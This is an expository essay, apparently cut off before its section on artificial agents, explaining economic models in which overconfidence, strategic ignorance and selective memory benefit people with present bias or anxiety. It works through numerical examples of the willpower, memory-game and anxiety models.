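# When overconfidence pays by motivating the person who holds it: three economic models and their relevance to artificial agents

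## Why accurate beliefs are normally best, and three ways the argument can fail

Overconfidence is the belief that one's ability or chance of success is higher than the evidence supports. Psychologists have documented it for decades, mostly as a defect. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, note that researchers have used it to explain failed businesses, lawsuits, stock market bubbles and wars. In the early 2000s, three pairs of economists worked out conditions under which overconfidence can benefit the person who holds it, even if it doesn't influence anyone else. In one model the inflated belief gets a person with weak willpower to work, in another it improves performance directly, and in the third it is pleasant to hold. Each result depends on a particular feature of the person, so it carries over to an artificial agent only if the agent has that feature too.

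All three models start from the standard case for accurate beliefs and drop one of its assumptions.

### Calibration and overconfidence

A person is calibrated if the things they judge 70% likely happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they state. This is a weaker property than being well informed. If it rains on three days in ten, someone who puts the chance of rain at 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be wet. Most people are not even calibrated. *Confidence-Enhanced Performance* (Compte and Postlewaite, 2004) summarizes quiz experiments in which people who were 90% certain of an answer were typically right about 60% of the time.

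Moore and Healy distinguish three errors that are all called overconfidence. Overestimation is judging your own performance too highly, as when a student thinks he got five quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is ranking yourself too highly against others, as when a student thinks she came top but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too certain. For example, when people give ranges that they are 90% sure contain a figure such as the length of the Nile, the ranges contain the true figure less than half the time.

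Overestimation and overplacement often run in opposite directions. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others, and on easy tasks they tend to do the reverse. Moore and Healy attribute this to people having imperfect information about their own scores and even less about other people's. Suppose a student expects everyone to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but it is so easy that everyone scores 9. She has a rough sense of how she did, so she raises her estimate of her own score to 8. She knows less about her classmates, so she raises her estimate of their scores only to 6.5. She now underestimates her own score and also believes she beat the class, even though she reasoned sensibly and had no wish to flatter herself.

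Compte and Postlewaite cite a survey of 168 federal magistrate judges in the United States. Nearly 88% of those who answered placed themselves in the half whose decisions higher courts overturn least often. This is a striking case of overplacement, but it does not show that the judges misjudged how often higher courts overturn them. In the three economic models, "overconfidence" means overestimation, which is too high an opinion of one's own ability or chances.

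### The case for accuracy

Compte and Postlewaite set out the standard argument with a lawyer who decides which cases to accept. Winning a case is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. Taking a case has a cost c, because she could spend the time on safer work such as drawing up a will. The cost varies from case to case, and she knows it before she decides. If she believes her chance of winning is p, she accepts whenever p is at least c.

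Her true chance of winning is q, so a case is worth q − c to her on average. If her belief is accurate, she accepts exactly the cases worth accepting. If p is above q, the only change is that she also accepts cases whose cost lies between q and p, each of which leaves her worse off on average.

Suppose q is 0.5 and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With an accurate belief, she accepts the half of cases that cost less than 0.5. These gain her 0.25 each on average, or 0.125 per case offered. If she instead believes her chance is 0.7, she also accepts the fifth of all cases that cost between 0.5 and 0.7. These lose her 0.1 each on average, so her payoff falls by 0.02 to 0.105. Underconfidence of the same size lowers her payoff by the same amount. If she believes her chance is 0.3, she rejects a fifth of all cases, each worth 0.1 on average, and her payoff is again 0.105. In general, her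 payoff per case offered is qp − p²/2, which is highest when p equals q.

A companion result concerns information. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent who maximizes expected payoff never does worse, on average, by looking at free evidence before choosing. (The idea is older. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces it through an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by Leonard Savage.)

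Suppose a case costs the lawyer 0.4 and is equally likely to be strong, with a 0.8 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.2 chance. Without reading the file, she puts her chance at 0.5, accepts the case, and expects to gain 0.1. If she can read the file for free, she accepts only a strong case, which gains her 0.4 half the time, so she expects 0.2. If the case cost only 0.1, she would accept it whether it was strong or weak, and reading the file would make no difference.

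The general proof has the same shape. Let A stand for the possible acts and E for the possible findings, and write EU(A | E) for the expected payoff of an act given a finding. Then

average over E of [ max over A of EU(A | E) ] ≥ max over A of [ average over E of EU(A | E) ]

The left side applies to an agent who looks first and can choose an act based on what it finds, while the right side applies to an agent who must choose one act for all findings.

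This argument has preconditions. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists three, of which two matter here. The agent's choices must not alter the probabilities of the states of the world, and the agent must be dynamically consistent, meaning that the later self who acts on the evidence wants what the earlier self wanted. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, identifies another: an act must have the same results whether or not the agent has learned the answer. In his simplest counterexample, a plot summary of a crime novel offers free information about the book but spoils the pleasure of reading it, so a person who wants the suspense is right to refuse the summary.

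### Three assumptions that can fail

The better-known explanation of why overconfidence might be beneficial comes from contests. In the model in *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009), overconfident individuals claim resources that stronger but more cautious rivals leave unchallenged, and they take over the population if the prize is large enough relative to the harm from a fight. The three economic models each involve only one person, so any benefit has to come from how the belief affects that person.

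For such a person, the argument for accuracy holds only if three things are true. Her decision criterion, the rule she uses to choose when she acts, must match her welfare, the standard for judging how well she does overall. Her beliefs must not affect her odds. And she must not value beliefs apart from the choices they lead to.

In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, Bénabou and Tirole (2002) drop the assumption that people make decisions by the same criterion used to judge their welfare. Their agent gives too much weight to the present and shirks worthwhile tasks, and confidence counteracts the shirking. Compte and Postlewaite let beliefs affect the chance of success, as when an anxious lawyer argues badly. In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) let people value beliefs for their own sake, since someone who expects good things enjoys the prospect now.

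The crime novel example illustrates the last two fairly well. If reading a discouraging file makes the lawyer nervous and lowers her chance of winning, or just makes her miserable, then accepting the case after reading the file has different consequences from accepting it without reading, and Good's inequality no longer applies. In the willpower model, dynamic consistency fails instead.

### Present bias

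Economists usually assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, so each period of delay multiplies the value of a payoff by a factor δ, a little below 1. Someone who discounts like this may be impatient, but if she now prefers one future date to another, she will still prefer it when that date arrives.

Real people do reverse their earlier choices. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) give the example of choosing between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. If asked in February, virtually everyone would choose the seven hours. When April 1 arrives, most are apt to put the work off until April 15.

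The standard way to model this is quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which Sarver (2024), in *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, credits to Phelps and Pollak (1968) and Laibson (1997). A person at date t values a stream of payoffs u as

U(t) = u(t) + β[δu(t+1) + δ²u(t+2) + δ³u(t+3) + …]

The model adds β, a number below 1 that multiplies every later payoff but not the present one. This extra weight on the present is called present bias. If β = 0.8 and, for simplicity, δ = 1, then in February, when both work dates are in the future, seven hours of work feel like 5.6 and eight hours feel like 6.4. The person therefore plans to work on April 1. When April 1 comes, the seven hours count in full while the eight hours still feel like 6.4, so she postpones the work. Any β below 7/8 produces the same reversal.

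In this example, she knows exactly how long the work takes on each date, so more accurate beliefs about it would not help her. Her problem is that the self who plans and the self who acts want different things, and economists often treat them as two players in a game. Bénabou and Tirole call them Self 0 and Self 1. They also confirm that when β equals 1, the familiar result returns and information never hurts.

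When a person's two selves conflict, a model has to choose which one's view to judge her by. O'Donoghue and Rabin favour the long-run view, the one a fully informed person would take in advance about her own conduct. That is a natural choice, but He and Zhou (2021), in their survey *Who Are I*, point out that there is no uniform criterion for ranking the different ways of coping with such a conflict. When a model of willpower implies that overconfidence "pays", it means that the person is better off by the standard of her long-run self.

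Overconfidence about one's own self-control can help or harm a present-biased person, depending on whether the reward or the unpleasant part comes first. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare sophisticated people, who foresee their own weakness, with naive people, who expect to behave well tomorrow. When a task is unpleasant now and its benefits come later, naive people can keep putting it off, each time sure that they will do it next time, and even a tiny present bias can do them great harm. When the reward comes first, naive people can do better than sophisticated ones. They resist a small treat today because they overestimate their patience in waiting for a larger one, whereas sophisticated people expect to give in later and so give in at once.

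### Why a small error costs so little

Even where overconfidence has some benefit, it still leads to bad decisions. When the error in belief is small, however, the benefit is larger than the harm from those decisions. The lawyer's numbers show why.

Suppose her true chance is 0.5 and she believes it is 0.5 + x. The error makes her accept an extra fraction x of the cases offered. She loses x on the worst of these and x/2 on average, so her total loss is x times x/2, or x²/2. Halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter, because she makes half as many mistakes and each loses her half as much on average. Economists call a loss proportional to x² second-order and a gain proportional to x first-order.

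Now suppose that the inflated belief also brings a benefit of 0.05x from some other source. (The figure is arbitrary and deliberately small.)

| Error x | Benefit | Loss from bad decisions | Net effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 | +0.00045 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.00125 | +0.00125 |
| 0.10 | 0.0050 | 0.00500 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.0100 | 0.02000 | −0.01000 |

The best error here is 0.05. A smaller benefit would make the best error smaller, but some positive error is still better than none as long as the benefit is proportional to x. Compte and Postlewaite apply this reasoning when the benefit is better performance, and Brunnermeier and Parker apply it when the benefit is the pleasure of anticipation.

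The argument justifies only a small error by someone whose beliefs are otherwise accurate. Compte and Postlewaite warn that larger increases in confidence can be very harmful, and for someone already overconfident by 0.2, even a small further increase does more than negligible harm. The argument also assumes that the costs of cases are spread over a range, so that a slight error affects only a few decisions. If every case cost 0.52, a belief of 0.51 would do no harm, but a belief of 0.52 would lead the lawyer to accept every case at a loss of 0.02 each.

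With present bias, an accurate belief no longer leads the lawyer to the best decisions. Suppose she bears the cost of a case today and collects the fee later, with β = 0.8. If she correctly believes that her chance of winning is 0.5, she accepts only cases that cost up to 0.4, although by her own long-run standard cases that cost up to 0.5 are worth taking. If she becomes slightly more confident, she also accepts cases that cost just over 0.4, and each of them gains her nearly 0.1 on average. Slight overconfidence therefore helps her even without a separate benefit to offset bad decisions, because the first decisions it changes are ones she was getting wrong.

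## How confidence offsets weak willpower

The present-biased lawyer turned away cases that were worth taking, and slight overconfidence led her to accept some of them. Bénabou and Tirole built a model of this effect that specifies exactly how confident a person with weak willpower should be and explains why she might avoid learning about her own ability.

### Two thresholds for the same task

Suppose a scientist plans to write a grant application next month. At date 0 (now), she decides how much to find out about her chances. At date 1, she either writes the application, which takes effort c, or lets the deadline pass. At date 2, she receives a grant worth V if the application succeeds and nothing if it fails. Her chance of success is θ, which Bénabou and Tirole call her ability. She doesn't know θ exactly, but because she is risk-neutral, her choice depends only on her average estimate of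 it, θ̄, which they call her self-confidence.

When date 1 arrives, Self 1 feels the effort in full but discounts the grant by both δ and β. Writing the application is worth

−c + βδθ̄V

to her, so she works only if θ̄ is above c/(βδV).

At date 0 the effort and the grant both lie in the future, and Self 0 values the plan at

βδ(−c + δθ̄V)

Here β multiplies both the cost and the benefit, so it doesn't affect whether the plan looks worthwhile. Self 0 wants Self 1 to write whenever θ̄ is above c/(δV), which is a lower threshold than Self 1's.

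If δ = V = 1, c = 0.3 and β = 0.75, Self 0 wants the work done when the estimated chance of success is above 0.3, but Self 1 does it only when the estimate is above 0.4. At an estimate of 0.35, the application is worth 0.05 by the long-run standard. On the day, it feels like a loss of about 0.04, so the scientist doesn't work on it.

Confidence helps because it lifts her estimate over the higher bar. Bénabou and Tirole point out that the same argument works if she is unsure about the size of the grant or the difficulty of the writing rather than her talent, since only the ratio θδV/c, the long-term return on effort, matters.

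### The belief Self 0 would choose

If Self 0 could give Self 1 any estimate she liked, and Self 1 naively accepted it, how much should Self 0 exaggerate?

For this question Bénabou and Tirole let the cost of effort vary, so that Self 0 doesn't know in advance how hard the work will be. If Self 1 believes her chance is b, she works whenever c is below βδbV. Self 0 wants her to work whenever c is below δθV, where θ is the true chance. The two rules coincide when βb = θ, so the ideal belief is

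b = θ/β

If β = 0.75 and the true chance is 0.6, Self 0 would like Self 1 to believe it is 0.8. Suppose every cost between 0 and 1 is equally likely and δ = V = 1. The payoffs below are averages per task, measured by the long-run standard.

| Self 1's belief | Works if the cost is below | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 (accurate) | 0.450 | 0.169 |
| 0.7 | 0.525 | 0.177 |
| 0.8 (ideal) | 0.600 | 0.180 |
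| 0.9 | 0.675 | 0.177 |
| 1.0 | 0.750 | 0.169 |

With an accurate belief, she skips worthwhile tasks that cost between 0.45 and 0.6. If she is certain of success, she takes on tasks that cost between 0.6 and 0.75, which aren't worth doing, and she ends up no better off than with the accurate belief. If she believes her chance of success is 0.8, she makes exactly the choices that someone with accurate beliefs and no present bias would make.

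The scientist's overconfidence is a compensating bias, an error in belief that improves results only because it offsets another flaw. If she overcame her present bias but still believed 0.8, her payoff would fall to 0.16, and she would do better to correct the belief. The ideal amount of overconfidence also depends on how strong the present bias is. With β = 0.9, the best belief is about 0.67. Overconfidence can't always fully offset present bias. If the true chance is 0.9 and β is 0.75, the formula gives a best belief of 1.2, but a probability can't exceed 1, so even complete certainty leaves Self 1 doing too little.

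However, Self 1 usually knows that she had reasons to flatter herself. How far she can still do so, for instance through selective memory, is a separate problem. Self 0 can also leave Self 1 uninformed, which requires no false statement.

### When it pays not to know

The idea comes from Carrillo and Mariotti's *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (2000), which models an agent tempted by a good that affects her future welfare to an unknown extent. She can learn the extent for free but can't commit herself to future choices. Carrillo and Mariotti show that she may deliberately stop learning before she knows the answer, a choice they call strategic ignorance, and that all her successive selves are then better off than if she had learned everything.

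Bénabou and Tirole apply the idea to ability. Suppose the scientist has a frank colleague who can tell her exactly what θ is, and suppose that her own estimate is high enough that she will write the application if she doesn't ask. What the colleague's verdict does depends on θ:

- If θ is below c/(δV), the verdict stops her from writing an application that isn't worth the effort, so she gains.
- If θ is between c/(δV) and c/(βδV), the application is worth writing but the verdict discourages her, so she loses.
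- If θ is above c/(βδV), she writes it either way.

Let f(θ) be the probability density that she assigns to each possible value of θ. The value of asking is then G − L, where

G = ∫ (c − δθV) f(θ) dθ, for θ from 0 to c/(δV)

L = ∫ (δθV − c) f(θ) dθ, for θ from c/(δV) to c/(βδV)

(Self 0 discounts the whole difference by βδ, which doesn't change its sign.) G is the gain from avoiding pointless effort and L is the loss of motivation. When β equals 1, the two thresholds are the same and L is zero, so Good's theorem holds for people without present bias.

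In the earlier example, c = 0.3 and β = 0.75, so the thresholds are 0.3 and 0.4. If the scientist considers every θ between 0.25 and 0.75 equally likely, there is a 10% chance that θ is below 0.3. She then gains 0.025 on average from hearing the verdict, so G = 0.0025. There is a 20% chance that θ is between 0.3 and 0.4. She then loses 0.05 on average from hearing it, so L = 0.01. Because L is larger than G, she is better off not asking.

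If every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, her average estimate is still 0.5, but there is a 30% chance that the application isn't worth writing, in which case the verdict would save her 0.15 on average. G rises to 0.045 and L falls to 0.005, so she should ask for the verdict. Staying ignorant is better for people who are fairly sure that the task is worth doing and doubt only whether they will feel like doing it.

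Whether ignorance benefits her also depends on the strength of her present bias. In the narrower case, it does if β is between 0.6 and about 0.86. Above that range, her bias is weak enough that the verdict would rarely discourage her from anything worthwhile. Below it, her bias is so strong that she wouldn't write the application even without the verdict, so she has no motivation to protect. In the wider case, ignorance doesn't benefit her at any value of β.

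Bénabou and Tirole use "overconfidence" for the harmful case, in which θ is below 0.3 and she works anyway because she doesn't know it. But her estimate of 0.5 is correct given what she knows, so she is perfectly calibrated. Strategic ignorance therefore shows that a present-biased person can be better off with less information, which is weaker than showing that she is better off believing something her evidence doesn't support. The θ/β result supports the stronger claim, but only if Self 1 can be fooled.

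Avoiding information doesn't always serve a person's long-run interests. In the restaurant-style meal experiment in *Strategic self-ignorance*, 58% of subjects chose to ignore free information about calories, which led those at risk to eat significantly more. The proposed explanation is that not knowing spares people the guilt of overindulging. Bénabou and Tirole's Self 1 has no such motive, and she always wants to know how much her effort will achieve because it helps her choose well by her own short-sighted standard. Finding that present-biased people avoid information is therefore not enough to tell which model is right. One also has to know whether the information would have discouraged them from working or from overindulging.

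### Who avoids feedback and who seeks it

A person with little confidence, by contrast, has reason to seek feedback. If her estimate is below c/(βδV), she won't do the work without feedback, so bad news can't discourage her further and good news might get her started. In the table, c = 0.3 and β = 0.75 stay fixed while the scientist's range of estimates moves upwards, with every value in the range equally likely.

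| θ is somewhere between | Average estimate | Writes without asking? | Value of asking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 | No | +0.03 |
| 0.1 and 0.6 | 0.35 | No | +0.08 |
| 0.2 and 0.7 | 0.45 | Yes | 0 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.50 | Yes | −0.0075 |
| 0.3 and 0.8 | 0.55 | Yes | −0.01 |
| 0.35 and 0.85 | 0.60 | Yes | −0.0075 |
| 0.4 and 0.9 | 0.65 | Yes | 0 |

Bénabou and Tirole expect people in the first two rows to seek feedback eagerly, and even to choose tasks that are too hard for them if the result would be revealing. They call such choices "gambles for resurrection" of self-esteem. They also state that feedback is worth more to these people when β is lower, but their formula implies the reverse. If β falls to 0.7 in the second row, Self 1's threshold rises to about 0.43, fewer verdicts are good enough to get her working, and the value of asking drops from 0.08 to about 0.073.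 A lower β does, however, put more people in this position.

Bénabou and Tirole prove that, among people confident enough to work, if one person prefers ignorance, so does anyone more confident. (One person is "more confident" than another if the ratio of the first person's probability density to the second's rises with θ. A higher average isn't enough.) The more confident person has more to lose from the truth. The loss doesn't keep growing with confidence, however. Someone whose worst possible θ is already above 0.4 loses nothing by hearing the truth from the colleague, as in the last row.

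Experiments on whether people with high or low self-esteem are more defensive about it haven't given a firm answer, though somewhat more of them point to high self-esteem. In *Self-Knowledge and Self-Regulation*, Bénabou and Tirole (2001) argue that this is to be expected, because two people with the same average estimate can want opposite things, like the scientist with the narrow range and the scientist with the wide one. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that experimenters measure present bias instead. That seems a better predictor, but judging by the numbers above, it would probably work only up to a point, since a person whose present bias is strong enough will no longer work without feedback and starts looking for it.

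### Paying to stay ignorant

Sometimes people can avoid learning about their ability only by sacrificing performance. Suppose a smaller competition this month would reveal the scientist's ability if she prepared her entry properly. She could instead write it the night before, after several drinks, so that she would learn nothing from a rejection. Psychologists call this self-handicapping. In experiments, people with fragile self-confidence have chosen to take performance-impairing drugs before an intelligence test. In ordinary life, people under-prepare or set themselves goals so ambitious that failure is almost certain.

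If sabotage costs her h today, Bénabou and Tirole show that she will choose it when

βδ(L − G) ≥ h

In the narrow case above, the left side is 0.75 × 0.0075, or about 0.0056. The planned application is worth 0.15 to her at date 0, so she would give up just under 4% of its value to avoid finding out how good she is. Because that share is small, the model best explains self-handicapping that sacrifices little, as it often does in the laboratory.

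It is harder to predict who will sabotage their own performance. More confident people have more to lose from bad news, but they are less likely to receive it and may lose more by spoiling today's performance. Bénabou and Tirole find that when sabotage sacrifices little, more confident people are more likely to do it. Otherwise, they could be either more or less likely to do it than less confident people.

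People apparently handicap themselves more in public, where doing so also gives them an excuse in front of others. The model covers only the private motive, so the experiments on self-handicapping support it at most partly.

### When pessimism motivates

So far, a higher chance of success has made effort more worthwhile. Economists call ability and effort complements in this case. Sometimes they are substitutes, meaning that an able person gains less from working hard. It is then useful for a person with weak willpower to underestimate their own ability.

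A student has an exam that she can only pass or fail. Passing has a value of 1 to her, and the effort of studying has a value of −0.2. She is certain to pass if she studies and has a 0.75 chance if she doesn't. Studying therefore has an expected benefit of 0.25, which justifies the effort by her long-run standard. But with β = 0.75, the benefit feels like only 0.19 when the time comes to study, so she doesn't study. If she believed that her chance of passing without studying was 0.7, the benefit would feel like 0.225 and she would study. Self 0 would ideally have her believe that her chance of failing without studying is 1/β times the true chance, which is a third instead of a quarter.

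Psychologists call this defensive pessimism. A student puts her earlier good grades down to luck, or a young researcher plays down what he has achieved compared with what tenure will require. Bénabou and Tirole show that pass-fail rewards produce it under fairly general conditions. They let performance be the product of ability θ, effort e and a random shock, and pay V only if performance reaches a cutoff p. If h(x) is the density of the shock, effort falls as ability rises whenever

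x·h′(x)/h(x) > −1

over the relevant values of x = p/(θe), the shock needed to pass.

Similarly, a temptation such as smoking gives pleasure now and may cause harm later, so Self 0 wants Self 1 to believe that the risk is high. Bénabou and Tirole mention studies suggesting that most people overestimate the health risks of smoking. In general, Self 0 favours whatever error makes the neglected action look more worthwhile, which may be optimism or pessimism depending on the task.

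This suggests a way to distinguish the willpower theory from the theory that people just enjoy thinking well of themselves. An experimenter could compare how people treat news about their ability when ability and effort are complements and when they are substitutes. People who only want to feel good should welcome flattering news in both cases, while people who are managing their motivation should resist it when it would tempt them to coast. The test isn't perfect because, as Bénabou and Tirole acknowledge, someone may also keep her expectations low to enjoy success more.

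### When nerve fails instead of patience

A person can also abandon a plan because she loses her nerve. *Anxiety and Pro-cyclical Risk Taking with Bayesian Agents* (Eisenbach and Schmalz, 2015) replaces present bias with anxiety, defined as an aversion to risk that grows as the risk gets closer.

Experiments have found that some people become more cautious as a risk gets closer. In Welch (1999), people were offered $1 to tell a joke in front of a class the following week. When the time came, 67% of those who had agreed backed out, and none of those who had refused changed their minds. Noussair and Wu (2006) had people choose between safer and riskier lotteries for real money, and more than a third were more cautious when the lottery was immediate than when it was three months away. Anxiety about imminent risks is therefore common but far from universal.

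Eisenbach and Schmalz illustrate the conflict with a choice between 1 for sure and a one-in-three chance of 4. Self 0 is neutral about risk and values the gamble at its average payoff of 1.33, so she plans to take it. Self 1 values payoffs at their square roots, so the gamble is worth 1/3 × 2, or about 0.67, to her. She values the sure payoff at 1, so she backs out. The two selves disagree whenever the chance of winning is between 1/4 and 1/2. Both options pay out at the same moment, so the disagreement doesn't depend on patience, and someone with β = 1 could have the same problem.

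Here too an inflated belief helps, up to a point. If Self 1 thinks her chance of winning is above 1/2, she takes the gamble as planned. But suppose the sure payoff varies and she learns it only at the last minute. Self 0 wants her to gamble whenever the sure payoff is below 1.33. If Self 1 believes her chance of winning is b, she gambles whenever the sure payoff is below 4b², so Self 0 wants her to believe the chance is about 0.58, though it is really 0.33. If she believed it was 0.7, she would turn down a sure 1.9 for a gamble worth 1.33 on average.

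In their full model, the person instead misjudges how spread out the gamble's outcomes are. The average payoff is the same in a calm state of the world and a dangerous one, but the outcomes vary more in the dangerous one, and Self 0 wants Self 1 to think that things are calm. This produces overprecision, whereas Bénabou and Tirole's model produces overestimation.

Surprisingly, the model predicts that people who are more anxious about imminent risks are more likely to be overconfident, because they have more to gain from it. It also predicts that people should be overconfident only about risks they are about to face. Eisenbach and Schmalz find support for this in a survey of chief financial officers by Ben-David and colleagues (2013). The officers gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the stock market's return over the next year, but the ranges contained it only 36% of the time.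 At longer horizons they were well calibrated. This fits the theory, but a one-year stock market forecast is only a rough proxy for a risk that someone is about to take.

### When someone else wants you to be confident

In all these cases, Self 0 manages Self 1's beliefs because she cares about what Self 1 will do. A parent who wants a child to study, or a manager who wants an employee to take on a hard project, has a similar motive. If confidence increases effort, both have a reason to build it up. In Bénabou and Tirole's account, this is true even if the child or employee has no present bias, as long as he is unsure of his own ability.

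The benefit may then go entirely to the other person. Take an employee with β = 1 who has a 0.25 chance of completing a project that would cost him 0.3 and earn him 1. He is right to turn it down. If his manager persuades him that his chance is 0.35, he accepts and loses 0.05 on average. If the manager gets a bonus of 0.4 when the project succeeds, she gains 0.1 on average, which is more than he loses. Her encouragement could benefit a present-biased employee whose actual chance was somewhat better, say 0.35, because the project would be worthwhile by his own long-run standard.

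Bénabou and Tirole see this as an advantage of their theory over one in which people simply enjoy a flattering self-image. Enjoyment explains why people like to be confident themselves, but not why they look for confident colleagues, teammates and soldiers, or why they work to keep up the morale of people whose happiness doesn't especially concern them.

Encouragement has limits, because the person receiving it can ask why it was given. Bénabou and Tirole (2003) show in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* that a reward can lower a person's opinion of the task or of himself when the manager, teacher or parent offering it knows more than he does. A child who is promised a toy for every book she reads may conclude that reading is unpleasant, or that her parents doubt she can do it. The reward still increases effort while it lasts, since otherwise a sensible parent wouldn't offer it, but the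 child's discouraging conclusion remains after the reward is withdrawn.

If practice helps talented people most, a manager has more reason to reward them, so an employee can instead take the offer of a bonus as a compliment. People who depend on someone's effort don't always want him to be confident. If they expect confidence to make him work less, they may play down his achievements, for the same reason that the student played down her own.

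## How a rational person can come to hold flattering beliefs

A person who tries to flatter herself can question her own motive, just as an employee can question why his manager encouraged him. The scientist may see that she would work better if she put her chance of success at 0.8, but wanting to believe this won't make her believe it as long as she remembers the evidence that it is 0.6. Bénabou and Tirole cite Jean-Paul Sartre's version of the problem, which is that someone who deceives herself would have to know and not know the same thing.

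In Bénabou and Tirole's explanation, a person can hold a flattering belief because the self who hears bad news and the self who acts exist at different dates. Self 0 hears the news, and Self 1 later decides whether to work, knowing only what she remembers. Bénabou and Tirole doubt that evolution gave people a fixed tendency to discount bad news about themselves, because overconfidence varies between tasks and over time, and many people are underconfident. People also work hard to defend their self-image, which would be odd if the bias were automatic.

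### Influencing one's own memory

For this to work, people need some influence over what they will remember, but they don't need to be able to delete a memory. After a harsh referee report, the scientist can look for reasons to think the referee was biased, spend her time with colleagues who admire her, and put the report in a drawer she rarely opens. Even if she can't weaken any memory, she can go over her successes more often than her failures, so that the successes come to mind more easily.

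She must also forget why she did these things. If she remembered that she got drunk to forget a report, she could work out that the report was bad. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that people usually can't make this inference because the same act has innocent explanations. A month later, she may remember drinking the wine but not whether she drank it for its own sake.

However, she knows that she has this tendency. Charles Darwin found that he forgot facts that contradicted his results far more readily than facts that supported them, so he made a rule of writing the contradictory ones down at once. Someone who knows this about herself can't assume that having no bad memories means nothing bad happened. Each self therefore reasons correctly from the information she has, though Bénabou and Tirole argue in their earlier survey that the person made up of all these rational selves is not rational.

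### The memory game

Suppose the scientist sends a pilot study to a referee at date 0. With probability 1 − q she receives a bad report, which means her chance of success with later projects is θL. With probability q she hears nothing bad, and her chance is θH, which is higher. If the report is bad, Self 0 chooses λ, the probability that Self 1 will remember it.

The scientist can lose a memory but can't invent one, so if Self 1 remembers a bad report, there was one. If she remembers nothing bad, either there was no bad report or she has forgotten it. The probability that there was none is

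r = q/(q + (1 − q)(1 − λ))

and her estimate of her chance of success is rθH + (1 − r)θL. The more often she forgets bad reports, the less a clear memory tells her.

Let q = 0.4, θL = 0.4 and θH = 0.8. If she always remembers bad reports, then r = 1, and her estimate is 0.8 when she recalls no bad report. If she never remembers them, then r = 0.4, and her estimate is 0.56, the average ability of people in her position, whatever the referee wrote.

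Suppose also that the cost of effort is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that δ = 1. Self 1 then works whenever the cost is below β times her estimate, the threshold from the willpower model. With β = 0.75, a scientist who remembers a bad report puts her chance at 0.4 and works whenever the cost is below 0.3. Her average payoff is 0.075 by the long-run standard. (As before, the payoffs leave out Self 0's own discounting by β.) The table shows her average payoff if she instead forgets the report, depending on how often she usually remembers such reports.

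| Habit | λ | r | Estimate if she recalls nothing bad | Works if the cost is below | Payoff if she forgets a bad report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honesty | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.060 |
| Mixture | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.075 |
| Denial | 0 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.080 |

A habit is an equilibrium if Self 0 has no reason to change it, given how far Self 1 trusts her memory, and if that trust is correct for the habit. The habits in all three rows are equilibria. If the scientist is usually honest with herself, Self 1 believes a clear memory completely. Forgetting a bad report would then make her confident enough to take on projects costing up to 0.6, although her real chance is only 0.4. That is worse than remembering the report, so she stays honest. If she usually forgets bad reports, Self 1 discounts a clear memory so heavily that forgetting one raises her estimate only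 to 0.56. This small increase does more good than harm, so she keeps forgetting. In the mixture, the good and harm from forgetting cancel exactly, so she has no reason to prefer forgetting or remembering.

*Mindful Economics* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) describes honesty and denial as different cognitive styles. Two people with the same abilities and willpower can settle into different styles, because each style creates the conditions in which it makes sense.

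### How willpower decides which habits are possible

With these numbers, forgetting a bad report is worthwhile whenever

β < 2/(2 + r)

The right side is about 0.67 when r = 1 and about 0.83 when r = 0.4. If β is below 0.67, the scientist gains from forgetting bad reports even if Self 1 trusts her memory completely, so denial is the only equilibrium. If β is above 0.83, she loses by forgetting even if Self 1 is as suspicious as possible, so honesty is the only equilibrium. Between these values, honesty, denial and a mixture of the two are all possible equilibria.

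Bénabou and Tirole prove that the same pattern holds for any distribution of costs under which Self 1 sometimes works and sometimes doesn't, as long as forgetting is free. They also point out that the chance of remembering bad news must jump at some value of β. Two people can therefore differ only slightly in willpower, yet one remembers every failure and the other remembers few or none.

The mixture is less believable than the other two. It requires r to equal exactly 2(1 − β)/β. If Self 1 became slightly more suspicious, Self 0 would do better to forget every bad report, and if Self 1 became slightly more trusting, Self 0 would do better to forget none. The mixture also implies, unexpectedly, that people with stronger willpower forget more, because λ falls from 1 to 0 as β rises from 0.67 to 0.83.

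Partly selective memory doesn't depend on this delicate balance if forgetting takes effort. Suppose β = 0.5 and the scientist must exert effort of −0.00067 × ln λ to lower her chance of remembering a bad report to λ. In the only equilibrium, she remembers one bad report in ten, because forgetting those too would take too much effort.

### Most people can be overconfident while the average error is zero

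When forgetting is free and β is about 0.825, the mixture has a λ of about 0.1. Among 100 scientists with this habit, 40 hear nothing bad and 60 receive a bad report, which 6 remember and 54 forget. The 94 who remember no bad report can't tell whether they never received one or forgot it, so they all put their chance of success at about 0.57.

Thus 54% overrate themselves by 0.17, 40% underrate themselves by 0.23, and 6% are right. The overestimates (0.54 × 0.17) and the underestimates (0.40 × 0.23) each total about 0.092, so the average error is zero. The people who underrate themselves are the able ones, who can't be sure that their good record is real.

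The average ability is 0.56, so 94% of these scientists also think they are better than average, though only by 0.01. Bénabou and Tirole mention a survey in which 94% of college professors thought they were better than their average colleague. The matching figures are a coincidence, but the example shows that such a survey doesn't prove that people reason badly.

The average error is zero for any λ. People with clear memories are correct about how many of them have forgotten something, so their estimate equals the true average for their group. In the model, most people can be overconfident if the rest are underconfident by a larger amount, but the population can't be overconfident on average. If researchers compared people's estimates with their actual chances and found that the average estimate was too high, selective memory combined with correct reasoning couldn't be the full explanation.

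### Self-doubt as the price of denial

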